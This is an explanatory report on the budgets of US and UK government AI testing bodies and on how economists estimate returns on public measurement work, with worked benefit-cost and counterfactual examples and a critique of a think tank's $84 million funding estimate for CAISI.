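# Funding and measured returns of government AI evaluation and measurement bodies

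## Government AI testing bodies and how a return on public money is calculated

An AI evaluation body is a government organisation that tests AI models and reports what they can do and how safe they are. Such bodies also build test methods, help write technical standards and brief officials. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a longer name in the autumn of 2026, and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute. Their findings have no market price, so sales figures can't show whether the work is worth its public funding. Economists faced the same problem with older government measurement work, especially at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. They have published dozens of estimates of the returns on that work since the 1990s. *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*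 (Link and Scott, 2012) reviewed 17 of them.

### The bodies and their mandates

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It describes itself as the country's lead agency for measurement science and standards (NIST, 2026). It was called the National Bureau of Standards until Congress renamed it in 1988. The 1988 law, as quoted by Link and Scott, also gave it the task of making American industry more competitive while continuing as the lead national laboratory for measurement, calibration and quality assurance.

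In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, reorganised the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI companies' main federal contact for testing and asked it to help industry develop voluntary standards. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and looks for back doors in adversaries' systems. He also asked it to guard against foreign regulation of American technology that the US government considers burdensome.

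The latest change of name barely changed this mandate. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The centre's NIST page, updated the next day, is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The six tasks it lists match those of 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Some federal agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Most documents about the centre use the shorter name CAISI.

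Other agencies hold much of the authority over security testing. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments that design the classified tests behind that decision only have to consult NIST. Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a June Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in CAISI. That same month, the House Science Committee (2026) was considering a bill to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

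The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said then that it would focus on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute worked on joint projects with its American counterpart both before and after the name change, according to a list of news from NIST.

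### What the work consists of

Most of CAISI's teams test models. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the Cyber team measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and the Chem/Bio team examines skills such as designing biological molecules. The Agent Security team attacks AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to see whether outsiders could hijack them. The Frontier Assessment team works with developers of the most capable models before release and compares American systems with foreign ones. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

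Companies take part in testing voluntarily. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before deployment. ExecutiveGov reported that developers often supply models with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can examine capabilities relevant to national security.

CAISI also develops sound testing methods. The Applied Systems team checks the validity of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models, because a benchmark can mislead if its tasks do not represent the skill in question. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre invited comments on draft practices for measuring uplift, the gain in people's performance when they work with an AI system. Other staff write guidelines on running AI agents securely, contribute to voluntary standards, and prepare briefings for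 other agencies, including the intelligence services.

### Why governments pay for measurement

Economists use the term infratechnology for shared technical tools, such as test methods and reference data, that a whole industry uses and no single firm can fully profit from. One example in Link and Scott's review is a reference material for sulphur in fossil fuels. NIST certifies how much sulphur a sample contains, and other laboratories and firms check their instruments against the sample. Companies further along the supply chain can then buy fuel whose sulphur content they trust. Much of the value comes from everyone using the same standard, because a buyer and a seller with different standards would still have to argue about whose reading was right.

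The same feature makes infratechnology a poor investment for any one company. Suppose a test method costs $2 million to develop and would save each of 50 firms $100,000. The industry would save $5 million in all, yet a firm acting alone would spend $2 million to save $100,000. It could try to charge the other 49, but it is hard to sell rivals a method they can read about, and a secret method cannot become a common standard. The result is a market failure, in which firms invest less than would be worthwhile for society. Companies sometimes pool their money or build a cruder tool, so the failure is seldom total. Link and Scott therefore describe infratechnologies as "quasi-public" goods, which industry and government both pay for.

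Some of CAISI's work fits this account closely. Any developer or outside evaluator could use a reliable method for measuring uplift, but none of them has much reason to pay for it alone. A briefing on one foreign model's weaknesses is different because its value depends on what officials or companies do after reading it, and it need not lead to a common standard.

### Benefits, costs and the counterfactual

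Economists try to measure the benefit as a gain in economic surplus, an approach Link and Scott trace to 1958 work by the economist Zvi Griliches. In the simplest case, an innovation makes a product cheaper to produce and competition brings the price down. If the price falls from $10 to $9 and people were already buying a million units a year, those buyers gain $1 million a year. The lower price also attracts some new buyers, who gain a little too. In more complicated markets, analysts add what producers earn above their costs.

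Surplus is hard to observe, so the NIST studies mostly counted costs that firms avoided. Interviewers asked companies what they would have spent on extra test equipment, measurement disputes with customers, or checking their own instruments if NIST had not done its work. Link and Scott argue that the resulting figures tend to be too low because the analysts could quantify only some of the benefits they identified.

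The programme's costs include spending by both the agency and industry. Tassey (2003), in *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D*, lists the agency's research labour, equipment, overheads and outreach, along with industry's share of the research. He also includes "pull" costs, the money firms spend to adopt a new method. Without these costs, an analysis would credit the programme with savings that firms had partly paid for themselves.

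The benefit of a public programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, including what others would have spent. Analysts can't observe this counterfactual, so they have to construct it. They may assume that firms would have kept using the old technology or that they would have built a substitute, and this choice can greatly change the estimated benefit.

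### From yearly figures to a return

Benefits usually arrive years after the spending, and a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today because today's dollar could earn a return. Analysts therefore reduce future benefits and costs by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, to compare them with present ones. The NIST studies in Link and Scott's review use 7% after inflation, which the White House Office of Management and Budget recommends as an approximation of the average pre-tax return on private capital. Economists dispute whether this rate suits public research.

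Let B and C be the benefits and costs in a given year, with year 0 as the start and year n as the end, and let r be the discount rate. The present value (PV) of the benefits is

PV(B) = B₀ + B₁/(1 + r) + B₂/(1 + r)² + … + Bₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

and the present value of the costs, PV(C), has the same form. Two measures follow directly:

Net present value = PV(B) − PV(C)

Benefit-cost ratio = PV(B) / PV(C)

A programme breaks even when its net present value is zero, which is the same as a ratio of 1. The social rate of return is the discount rate, i, at which a programme's benefits to everyone just equal its costs to everyone:

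0 = (B₀ − C₀) + (B₁ − C₁)/(1 + i) + … + (Bₙ − Cₙ)/(1 + i)ⁿ

The same formula is called the internal rate of return in corporate finance. The result is a private rate of return when the formula is applied to one firm's benefits and costs.

Take an invented programme that costs $10 million now and yields $5 million at the end of each of the next five years.

| Year | Cost ($m) | Benefit ($m) | Present value of benefit at 7% ($m) | Present value of benefit at 41% ($m) |
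|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.673 | 3.546 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 4.367 | 2.515 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 4.081 | 1.784 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 3.814 | 1.265 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.565 | 0.897 |
| Total | 10 | 25 | 20.50 | 10.01 |

At a 7% discount rate, the benefits are worth $20.5 million today. Dividing that by the $10 million cost gives a benefit-cost ratio of 2.05, and subtracting the cost gives a net present value of $10.5 million. The rate of return is the discount rate at which the net present value is zero, and it is found by trial and error. The net present value is about $0.18 million at 40% and about −$0.16 million at 42%, so the rate of return is about 41%.

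As Tassey explains, a project's internal rate of return is earned only on the money still tied up in it, because each year's benefits leave the project when they arrive. A 41% return therefore differs from 41% growth in a savings account. Ten million dollars compounding at that rate would reach about $56 million after five years, whereas this programme pays out $25 million in all.

The example also illustrates a market failure. Suppose one company paid the whole $10 million and could capture only $2 million of the $5 million yearly benefit, with the rest going to its rivals and customers. After five years it would have recovered its $10 million, a private rate of return of zero. At a 7% discount rate, it would have lost $1.8 million. No company would fund the work, although the social rate of return is still 41%.

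Now suppose instead that half of the yearly benefit would have come about without the programme, at no cost to anyone. Only $2.5 million a year then counts. This change in the counterfactual alone lowers the ratio from 2.05 to about 1.03, and the net present value from $10.5 million to about $0.25 million.

The three measures can also rank projects differently. Tassey compares a project that costs $10 million and returns $40 million a year later with one that costs $25 million and returns $65 million. The smaller project has the higher rate of return (300% against 160%), but at a discount rate of 25% the larger one has the higher net present value ($27 million against $22 million). If a laboratory can take on only one of them, the larger project adds more value. Tassey therefore recommends calculating all three measures wherever the data allow.

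Net present values also depend on the year they refer to. The $10.5 million above is a value at the start of the programme. Link and Scott suggest that a study of finished work should carry the figure forward to the year of the study, so that readers can compare it with investments available now. Carried forward five years at 7%, $10.5 million becomes about $14.7 million, while the ratio and the rate of return do not change.

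### Outputs, budgets and returns

Public bodies more often publish counts of what they have produced. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the ExecutiveGov report. In Tassey's terms, these evaluations are outputs, the direct technical products of a programme, whereas calculating a return requires outcomes, the effects on the people or industries the programme is meant to help. A single evaluation that led a developer to repair a serious flaw might have produced more benefit than forty that changed nobody's plans. Link and Scott likewise separate whether a programme met its goals from whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

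Budget comparisons also don't show whether a government is spending the right amount on measurement. Tassey reports that between 1977 and 2002, research spending by American industry grew 159% after inflation, while NIST's laboratory budget grew 92%. He gives three possible reasons why NIST's budget grew more slowly, all consistent with these figures. Policymakers may have overfunded NIST at first and later corrected this, or industry may have come to need less of what NIST provides. NIST may also have failed to set priorities with industry and demonstrate the value of its work, in which case the country was spending too little on measurement.

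## What the bodies cost and how their budgets are estimated

CAISI accounts for a very small part of the US budget. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the fiscal year ending in September 2026, and the White House has requested $27 million for 2027. Outside supporters say it needs $84 million or more a year. To calculate a return, an economist would instead need the value of all the resources that government and industry use to produce the tests.

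### CAISI's appropriation and its loan

Congress sets an agency's annual funding in an appropriations act, and an explanatory statement sets out how the agency should divide it. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-news service, quotes the 2026 statement as giving NIST's AI research "no less than" $55 million and CAISI "up to" $10 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists CAISI's existing base funding as $11 million.

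An appropriation can also differ from what an agency spends. Congress appropriated $51.0 million for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, but the agency committed only $38.2 million. For 2026 it expected to commit $70.0 million against an appropriation of $56.0 million, because it could draw on money left from earlier years. Treating the appropriations as the cost would overstate it by a third in 2025 and understate it by a fifth in 2026.

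CAISI's second source of money is a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which finances improvements to federal agencies' information technology. The fund put $10 million into NIST's AI evaluation work from July 2024, according to TMF's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. NIST has received the full amount and committed $6.2 million of it. The page gives the "repayment status" as 20%, which probably means NIST has paid back $2 million, but it includes no repayment schedule.

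A benefit-cost calculation counts the cost of this work when NIST spends the money on staff or computing. Later repayment transfers money within the government without using more resources, so including it would count the same cost twice. Repayment still matters to CAISI's managers if it comes out of budgets that could have paid for new tests.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for a larger CAISI, estimated in 2026 that the centre's total funding was about $15 million a year. It added half of the loan to the $10 million appropriation, since the loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026. But NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the loan fund, and none in 2026. Any loan money that CAISI used in 2026 was therefore probably left over from earlier transfers, and its total for the year could differ from $15 million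 by a few million dollars.

### The request for 2027

The White House's request would add $16.1 million to CAISI's $11 million base. NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million on research and published evaluations of the most capable models. It would create 34 posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations.

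| Type of spending | Increase ($m) | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.08 | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | 2.96 | 18% |
| Other services from outside the federal government | 2.13 | 13% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.92 | 12% |
| Equipment | 1.83 | 11% |
| Grants | 0.83 | 5% |
| Goods and services from other federal agencies | 0.58 | 4% |
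| Maintenance, supplies, travel and other items | 0.72 | 4% |
| Total | 16.05 | 100% |

Less than a third of the money would go to CAISI's own new staff. Most of the technical posts carry a salary of $143,913 or $169,279. Salaries would come to $4.9 million a year with all 34 posts filled, but NIST budgets only $3.7 million for the first year because it assumes the posts will be empty for a quarter of that year on average.

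The request also implies a rough cost for each extra report. NIST plans to publish eight testing reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, so the extra $16 million works out to $4 million per additional report. From 2029 the difference grows to seven reports a year, which would lower the figure to $2.3 million if the increase stayed the same size. Neither figure is the price of a single evaluation, because the increase also pays for test methods and other work.

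Some accounts give the request as $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows CAISI growing by $17 million from $11 million. The difference seems to come from inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million from the amount Congress enacted for 2026, but $0.9 million of that is an adjustment for higher costs and only $16.1 million is for new activity.

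CAISI's expansion is the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. One-off projects chosen by members of Congress account for $663 million of that cut. The request would also take $52.9 million from fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, and $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy. These cuts matter when judging returns because, if money for CAISI comes from other NIST laboratories, the country loses some of the kind of measurement work whose returns Link and Scott reviewed.

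### What Congress has done with the request

A House appropriations bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, slightly less than the White House wanted, according to Gates and Szakal. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives that figure but no separate amount for CAISI. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other science agencies.

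Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a final budget for these agencies, so a stopgap law has funded them since. It was due to expire on 11 December, and funding levels were still unsettled on 19 November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would move the expiry date to 19 March 2027. It includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department.

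Stopgap laws usually keep spending at the previous year's rate and leave out planned expansions. If the House text became law, CAISI could therefore wait almost half the fiscal year for its increase. The 34 new posts would probably stay empty for longer than the three months in NIST's calculation.

A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is $7 million less than the White House requested for 2027. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

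The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher amount but left the figure for later negotiation.

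### The UK institute and other bodies

Secondary accounts usually put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million a year. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $88 million, or nearly nine times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The gap in resources may be larger still, because when the British government launched the institute in 2023, it also promised priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million investment in public supercomputers. An institute that uses a public machine for free can have a smaller budget than one that rents the same computing, although taxpayers pay for the computing either way.

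Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. In 2024 Singapore gave this role to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, which it had set up two years earlier with S$50 million. Part of that money went to research on other kinds of trust technology, so the whole sum can't be counted as spending on AI testing. The budget of the European Union's AI Office also covers more than evaluation, because the office both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI law.

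These totals also cover different periods and stages of spending. A five-year promise is a poor guide to what an institute spent in its second year. Some bodies fund outside researchers from their own budgets, while others rely on a separate research council to do so. A parent department may pay for buildings, lawyers and recruitment without charging the institute. A fair comparison would take each body's actual spending in one year, add the cost of services it receives free, and subtract the cost of work that the other bodies don't do.

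### How the Institute for Progress reached $84 million

IFP estimated CAISI's needs from the tasks the government had given it. Many of these come from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, whose recommendations don't legally bind agencies. IFP judged how many people each task required after speaking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at institutions such as the UK institute. It then turned the staff numbers into a budget.

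IFP starts its calculation by assigning every employee a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It acknowledges that this figure is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior technical staff, who might need pay above the normal cap.

IFP then multiplies the salary by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $351,000 a year per person. It based the multiplier on NIST's 2025 accounts, in which internal operating costs, excluding outside contracts and grants, were 1.78 times salaries. Dividing IFP's cost for each of its four workstreams by $351,000 gives the approximate number of staff IFP assumed for each.

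| Workstream | Yearly cost ($m) | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Total | 52.0 | 148 |

IFP then adds leadership, operations, briefing and other support staff, at roughly one for every six to ten technical staff. It estimates other overheads at 10% of personnel costs, contracts and grants at 10% of personnel and overhead costs combined, and computing at 8% of that same combined total.

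Let P be the cost of all staff, in millions of dollars. The total is then

P × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × P

For a total of $84 million, P must be about $64.7 million. The budget then breaks down like this:

| Part of the budget | Calculation | Amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | Sum of the costs above | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 64.7 − 52.0 | 12.7 |
| Overheads | 10% of 64.7 | 6.5 |
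| Contracts and grants | 10% of 71.2 | 7.1 |
| Computing | 8% of 71.2 | 5.7 |
| Total | | 84.0 |

The $12.7 million for support staff would pay for about 36 people, or one for every four technical staff. That is more than IFP's stated ratios suggest. The total would be about $79 million with one for every six technical staff, and $74 million with one for every ten. IFP describes its figure as "up to" $84 million, so the difference doesn't greatly affect its case.

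The $26 million version is the smallest budget that IFP thinks would still contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan. The same formula implies about 57 staff, who could write baseline standards and run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks and hidden back doors. They would have little time for international standards or for helping to direct intelligence collection on foreign AI projects. The White House requested a similar amount, $27 million, but IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which have much stronger hacking abilities.

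### How firm the estimate is

In NIST's own request, the average salary for the 34 new posts is about $145,500, a quarter below IFP's figure. Using that salary in the model and changing nothing else would lower the $84 million to about $63 million. But CAISI might struggle to hire at those salaries, since it competes with AI companies for the same people.

NIST also plans to buy more for each person than IFP's model assumes. With all 34 posts filled for a full year, NIST's planned increase would cost about $520,000 per post, including contracts, equipment and computing, compared with about $456,000 per person in IFP's model. At NIST's rate, the 184 people in the larger version of CAISI would cost about $96 million.

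The 10% for overheads may partly double-count costs already in the 1.8 multiplier, which covers NIST's internal operations. Removing the 10% would lower the total by $7.6 million. Doubling computing's share from 8% to 16% would add only $5.7 million.

Most of the estimate therefore depends on the number of staff, which is also the hardest part to check. IFP argues that its numbers are conservative because, for instance, research on detecting back doors could use many more people before the benefit of adding another began to fall. It also expects CAISI's tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so staff could move to other work. That seems optimistic for tests of AI capabilities. Once models can do every task in a test, it no longer shows which model is stronger, and somebody has to write harder tasks.

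The model gives a reasonable estimate of the cost of employing and supporting about 150 technical staff, but it doesn't show that this is the right number. To judge that, an analyst would need to know how much the hundredth or the hundred-and-fiftieth person would add.

### The comparison with British spending

IFP also says that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its evaluation centre if it devoted the same fraction of its total government budget as the UK does. The article shows no working, but round figures allow a check. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year, and US federal spending is about $7 trillion. With £66 million for the UK institute, the calculation is

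£66 million / £1.3 trillion = 0.0051%

0.0051% × $7 trillion = about $355 million

This is less than half of IFP's figure of $850 million. The British total includes local government spending, but the American one excludes states and cities. Including them would raise US spending to roughly $11 trillion and the result to about $560 million, which is still well below IFP's figure.

With federal spending of $7 trillion, IFP's figure of $850 million implies either a budget of about £158 million for the UK institute or total British spending of about £540 billion. The second figure is closer to the budgets of government departments, which leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest. If IFP used a figure like that, it compared part of Britain's spending with all of the US government's. The direction of its claim holds in any case, since even $355 million is more than thirty times CAISI's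 2026 appropriation.

A country's total budget is also a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Finding out whether a model can design a dangerous virus costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, and any number of officials can read the result. Some costs do grow with size, since the United States has more agencies to brief and more AI companies to work with, but there is no reason for the whole testing budget to grow in proportion to spending on pensions and health care. IFP also makes a simpler and more useful comparison, which is that $84 million is close to the UK institute's funding.

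### A fighter jet is not a measure of benefit

IFP calls its $84 million proposal an "exceptional return on investment" for national security, arguing that the government could have a properly equipped CAISI for the cost of one F-35A fighter jet. It also compares the amount to a medium-sized project at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), just under an hour of Pentagon spending, and less than half the budget of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

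These comparisons show that the government could afford the centre, but they cover only costs, and calculating a return also requires an estimate of benefits. The comparison with a jet, for example, would be the same whether the centre's evaluations all prevented cyberattacks or went unread. IFP describes several possible benefits, including earlier warning of dangerous capabilities and better decisions about export controls, but it doesn't estimate how likely CAISI's work is to change such decisions or what the changes would be worth.

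The jet could serve as a benchmark if analysts knew how much security it provided and could show that CAISI would provide more. Both estimates would be difficult, and IFP attempts neither. IFP estimates costs and argues for more money, and its $84 million figure can be used as the cost in a future benefit-cost ratio.

### Costs outside the budgets

Company staff time is the most obvious missing cost. Developers who agree to testing have to set up access, explain how their models work and discuss the results. As an invented example, if a company assigned five engineers to a test for four weeks, and each cost it $500,000 a year, its staff cost would be about $190,000. Ten such tests would add $1.9 million, or 7% of the $27 million request.

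Access to the models also has a cost. A company might charge customers a high price for the same use, but that price includes profit, so it isn't the right figure for an economic analysis. If the company has spare computing capacity, the cost is mostly extra electricity and wear on equipment. If capacity is short, the cost is the value of the work that other customers can't do. Models with weakened safeguards also need tighter security because a leak could cause harm, and both the company and the government have to pay for that security.

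A body's budget can understate its costs when it borrows staff from other agencies. IFP suggests that agencies lend employees to CAISI without asking for repayment. The lending agencies would keep paying these employees, so their salaries would not appear in CAISI's budget. At IFP's rate of $351,000 a person, five employees on loan for a year would leave about $1.8 million out of that budget. IFP also mentions that other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. The same money would then appear in two budgets, and an analyst who added them together would count it twice.

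Recent changes at CAISI make the cost of its testing harder to track. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre were answering informally to a White House office. The budget overstates the cost of testing if NIST pays people who spend their time on White House business, and understates it if the White House pays people who still direct CAISI's tests.

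Release delays could cost more than all of this, but only in some circumstances. Take another invented example, a model whose future profits are worth $1 billion to its developer at the planned release date. If a 30-day delay simply moves all those profits back by 30 days, the loss at a 7% discount rate is

$1 billion × (1 − 1/1.07^(30/365)) = about $5.5 million

Suppose a competitor will make the model obsolete one year after the planned release date, even if the release is delayed. The developer then loses 30 of its 365 days of sales. If profits arrive evenly over the year, that is about $82 million, three times CAISI's requested budget. The loss to society would probably be smaller than the developer's, because some customers would buy from rivals, whose profits would rise. Customers who had to wait or use a worse product would also lose something.

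When estimating what a testing body costs, an analyst should count delay only if the testing causes it. A company loses little if it would have spent the executive order's 30-day early-access period on its own checks anyway, but it loses the full 30 days if it was otherwise ready to release. The same test can therefore cost almost nothing or tens of millions of dollars, depending on when the developer hands over the model.

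Companies face further costs after a test. A developer that learns of a flaw has to repair it, and firms that adopt a new security guideline have to change their systems and train staff. These are "pull" costs in Tassey's sense.

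## What would have been spent without the public body

Without a public programme, industry might have kept its old technology, paid for an equally good substitute, or used a worse one. The same programme can have a benefit-cost ratio of 8 under one of these assumptions and less than 1 under another. Companies, non-profits and other governments already test AI models, so an analyst can't credit CAISI with the full value of every test it runs.

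### Comparing with the old technology

Griliches's 1958 study of public research on hybrid corn measured the benefit as all the economic surplus gained by switching from ordinary corn to hybrids. With this method, a benefit-cost ratio above 1 means that the new technology was worth more than it cost. The method assumes that nobody else would have developed the technology, which Link and Scott suggest may be wrong for hybrid corn.

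Large farm-supply companies might have developed hybrid corn themselves. They had a reason to, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less, so farmers buy new seed every year. Farmers would then have had the better corn anyway, and the public research would only have saved the companies the cost of doing their own. The research would count as a success only if the government did the work for less than the companies would have spent. Link and Scott offer this as a possibility and don't estimate what the companies would have spent.

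The old technology is still the right comparison when no one would have tried to replace the public work. Analysts studying NIST's cholesterol programme also used this comparison, but they chose it to keep their estimate of the benefit low. NIST sells reference materials with precisely known cholesterol levels, which manufacturers and laboratories use to check their blood tests. The analysts assumed that private companies would not have tried to match NIST's accuracy. Link and Scott point out that medical laboratories were under pressure to improve their tests, so one could argue that someone would have had to develop accurate materials anyway.

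In the alternative considered, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, would have taken over the work. That would have raised the estimated benefit, because NIST could develop the method far more cheaply than the CDC. Usually a substitute lowers the benefit, since a company pays for one only if it expects to gain more than it spends. But a health agency under pressure to improve medical tests might go ahead at almost any reasonable cost.

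### Comparing with a private substitute

Link and Scott think industry would usually have tried to replace NIST's work. If the replacement would have been just as good, users would have had the same product either way, so the benefit of the public programme is the money industry saved. A benefit-to-cost ratio above 1 then means the public programme did the job for less than industry would have spent. Link and Scott prefer this comparison for judging public spending because it addresses doubts about whether government should do the work at all.

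The Baldrige National Quality Program publishes criteria that organisations use to assess and improve their own management. In a study of the programme, each surveyed organisation estimated what it would have spent to reach the same level of expertise without the programme. The analysts assumed that this spending would have worked equally well, so they counted no loss of quality.

Most of the 17 NIST studies lie between these extremes. Without the public programme, firms would have spent something on a worse substitute. The benefit is what they would have spent plus the value they would have lost. A ratio above 1 means that society did better with the public programme than it would have with the private substitute, counting both cost and quality.

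NIST supplies reference materials that manufacturers of radioactive drugs use to measure how radioactive their products are. In the study of these drugs, manufacturers expected that an industry group would need 5 to 10 years to become accepted as a replacement for NIST. Until then, they would have bought more measuring equipment and used more staff time to handle disputes with customers. Their measurement errors would have risen from 3% to between 5% and 10%, and errors in hospital doses would have risen from 10% to at least 15%.

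The analysts estimated that hospitals would have had to repeat 1% of diagnostic procedures, at $500 to $750 each, and 3% of treatments, at $1,500 to $2,500 each. The repeated diagnostic procedures would have cost $500,000 to $750,000 for every 100,000 performed. The analysts could not quantify the harm from doses that were too high, which might have been the largest loss.

One formula covers all of these cases. Let V be the value of the public programme's output to its users, S the value of the substitute they would have had without it, and R what they would have spent on that substitute. C is the programme's total cost to government and industry, and all four are present values. Then

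Benefit = R + (V − S)

Benefit-cost ratio = (R + V − S) / C

If nobody would have built a substitute, R and S are both zero and the ratio is V / C, as in Griliches's method. If the substitute would have been just as good, S equals V and the ratio is R / C.

### One programme, four ratios

Take an invented test method that costs government and industry $25 million in total and is worth $200 million to its users.

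| Without the programme | Private spending ($m) | Lost value ($m) | Benefit ($m) | Benefit-cost ratio | Net present value ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | 0 | 200 | 200 | 8.0 | 175 |
| Ten firms each spend $6m on an equally good method | 60 | 0 | 60 | 2.4 | 35 |
| Firms spend $30m on a method worth $150m | 30 | 50 | 80 | 3.2 | 55 |
| Firms share the cost of one equally good method | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.6 | −10 |

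The programme is the same in every row. Its ratio is higher when firms would have spent $30 million without it than when they would have spent $60 million, because the cheaper substitute would also have lost them $50 million in value.

The ratios of 2.4 and 0.6 differ only because of the assumption about whether the firms would have cooperated. Ten firms working separately would repeat much of the same research and spend $60 million between them. A shared method might cost more than any one firm's own, because it has to suit all ten, but at $15 million it would still be cheaper than the public programme. An analyst who assumes separate efforts should therefore explain why the firms could not have formed a consortium. For instance, they might distrust one another, or each might wait for the others to pay.

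A ratio of 0.6 means that society would have been $10 million better off if the government had left the work to industry. The method is still worth $200 million, eight times what it cost. That ratio of 8 shows that the method was worth having, but not whether firms would have built it themselves.

Substitutes may also arrive late. Suppose the $200 million comes as $48.8 million at the end of each of five years, discounted at 7%. If firms would have waited two years for an equally good free substitute, the delay would have cost them about $88 million. The ratio would be 3.5 even though firms would have spent nothing on the substitute. Several NIST studies rely on such delays. The one on data encryption assumed that industry would have needed about six years to catch up. In a study of NIST's model for depositing copper wiring in computer chips, companies expected that another organisation would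 have developed the same model after 2005, so the analysts counted benefits only from 2003 to 2005.

### How analysts find out what would have happened

To estimate what would have been spent without a public body, analysts mostly ask the people who use its services what they would do instead. For a study of thermocouples (electronic temperature sensors), analysts asked manufacturers what they would do if NIST stopped calibrating their reference instruments. Most suppliers of the wire used in the sensors said they would turn to foreign national laboratories. But ten of the twelve sensor manufacturers thought American industry would agree on its own measurement methods after about five years.

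The wire suppliers considered the foreign laboratories comparable to NIST in quality and price. The extra cost of using them would have come from paperwork, delays and less contact with the scientists. The analysts asked how many additional staff the companies would need and multiplied that number by the cost of employing each person. They counted these costs for five years, although some companies believed the costs would continue indefinitely.

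Adding up companies' separate answers can overstate what they would have spent. Each of the ten firms in the invented example might truthfully say that it would spend $6 million, because that is what it would cost to develop a method alone. Those answers add up to $60 million and give a ratio of 2.4. If the firms would have pooled their money, the right figure is $15 million. Interviewers would have to ask each company what it thinks its competitors would do, and the company may not know.

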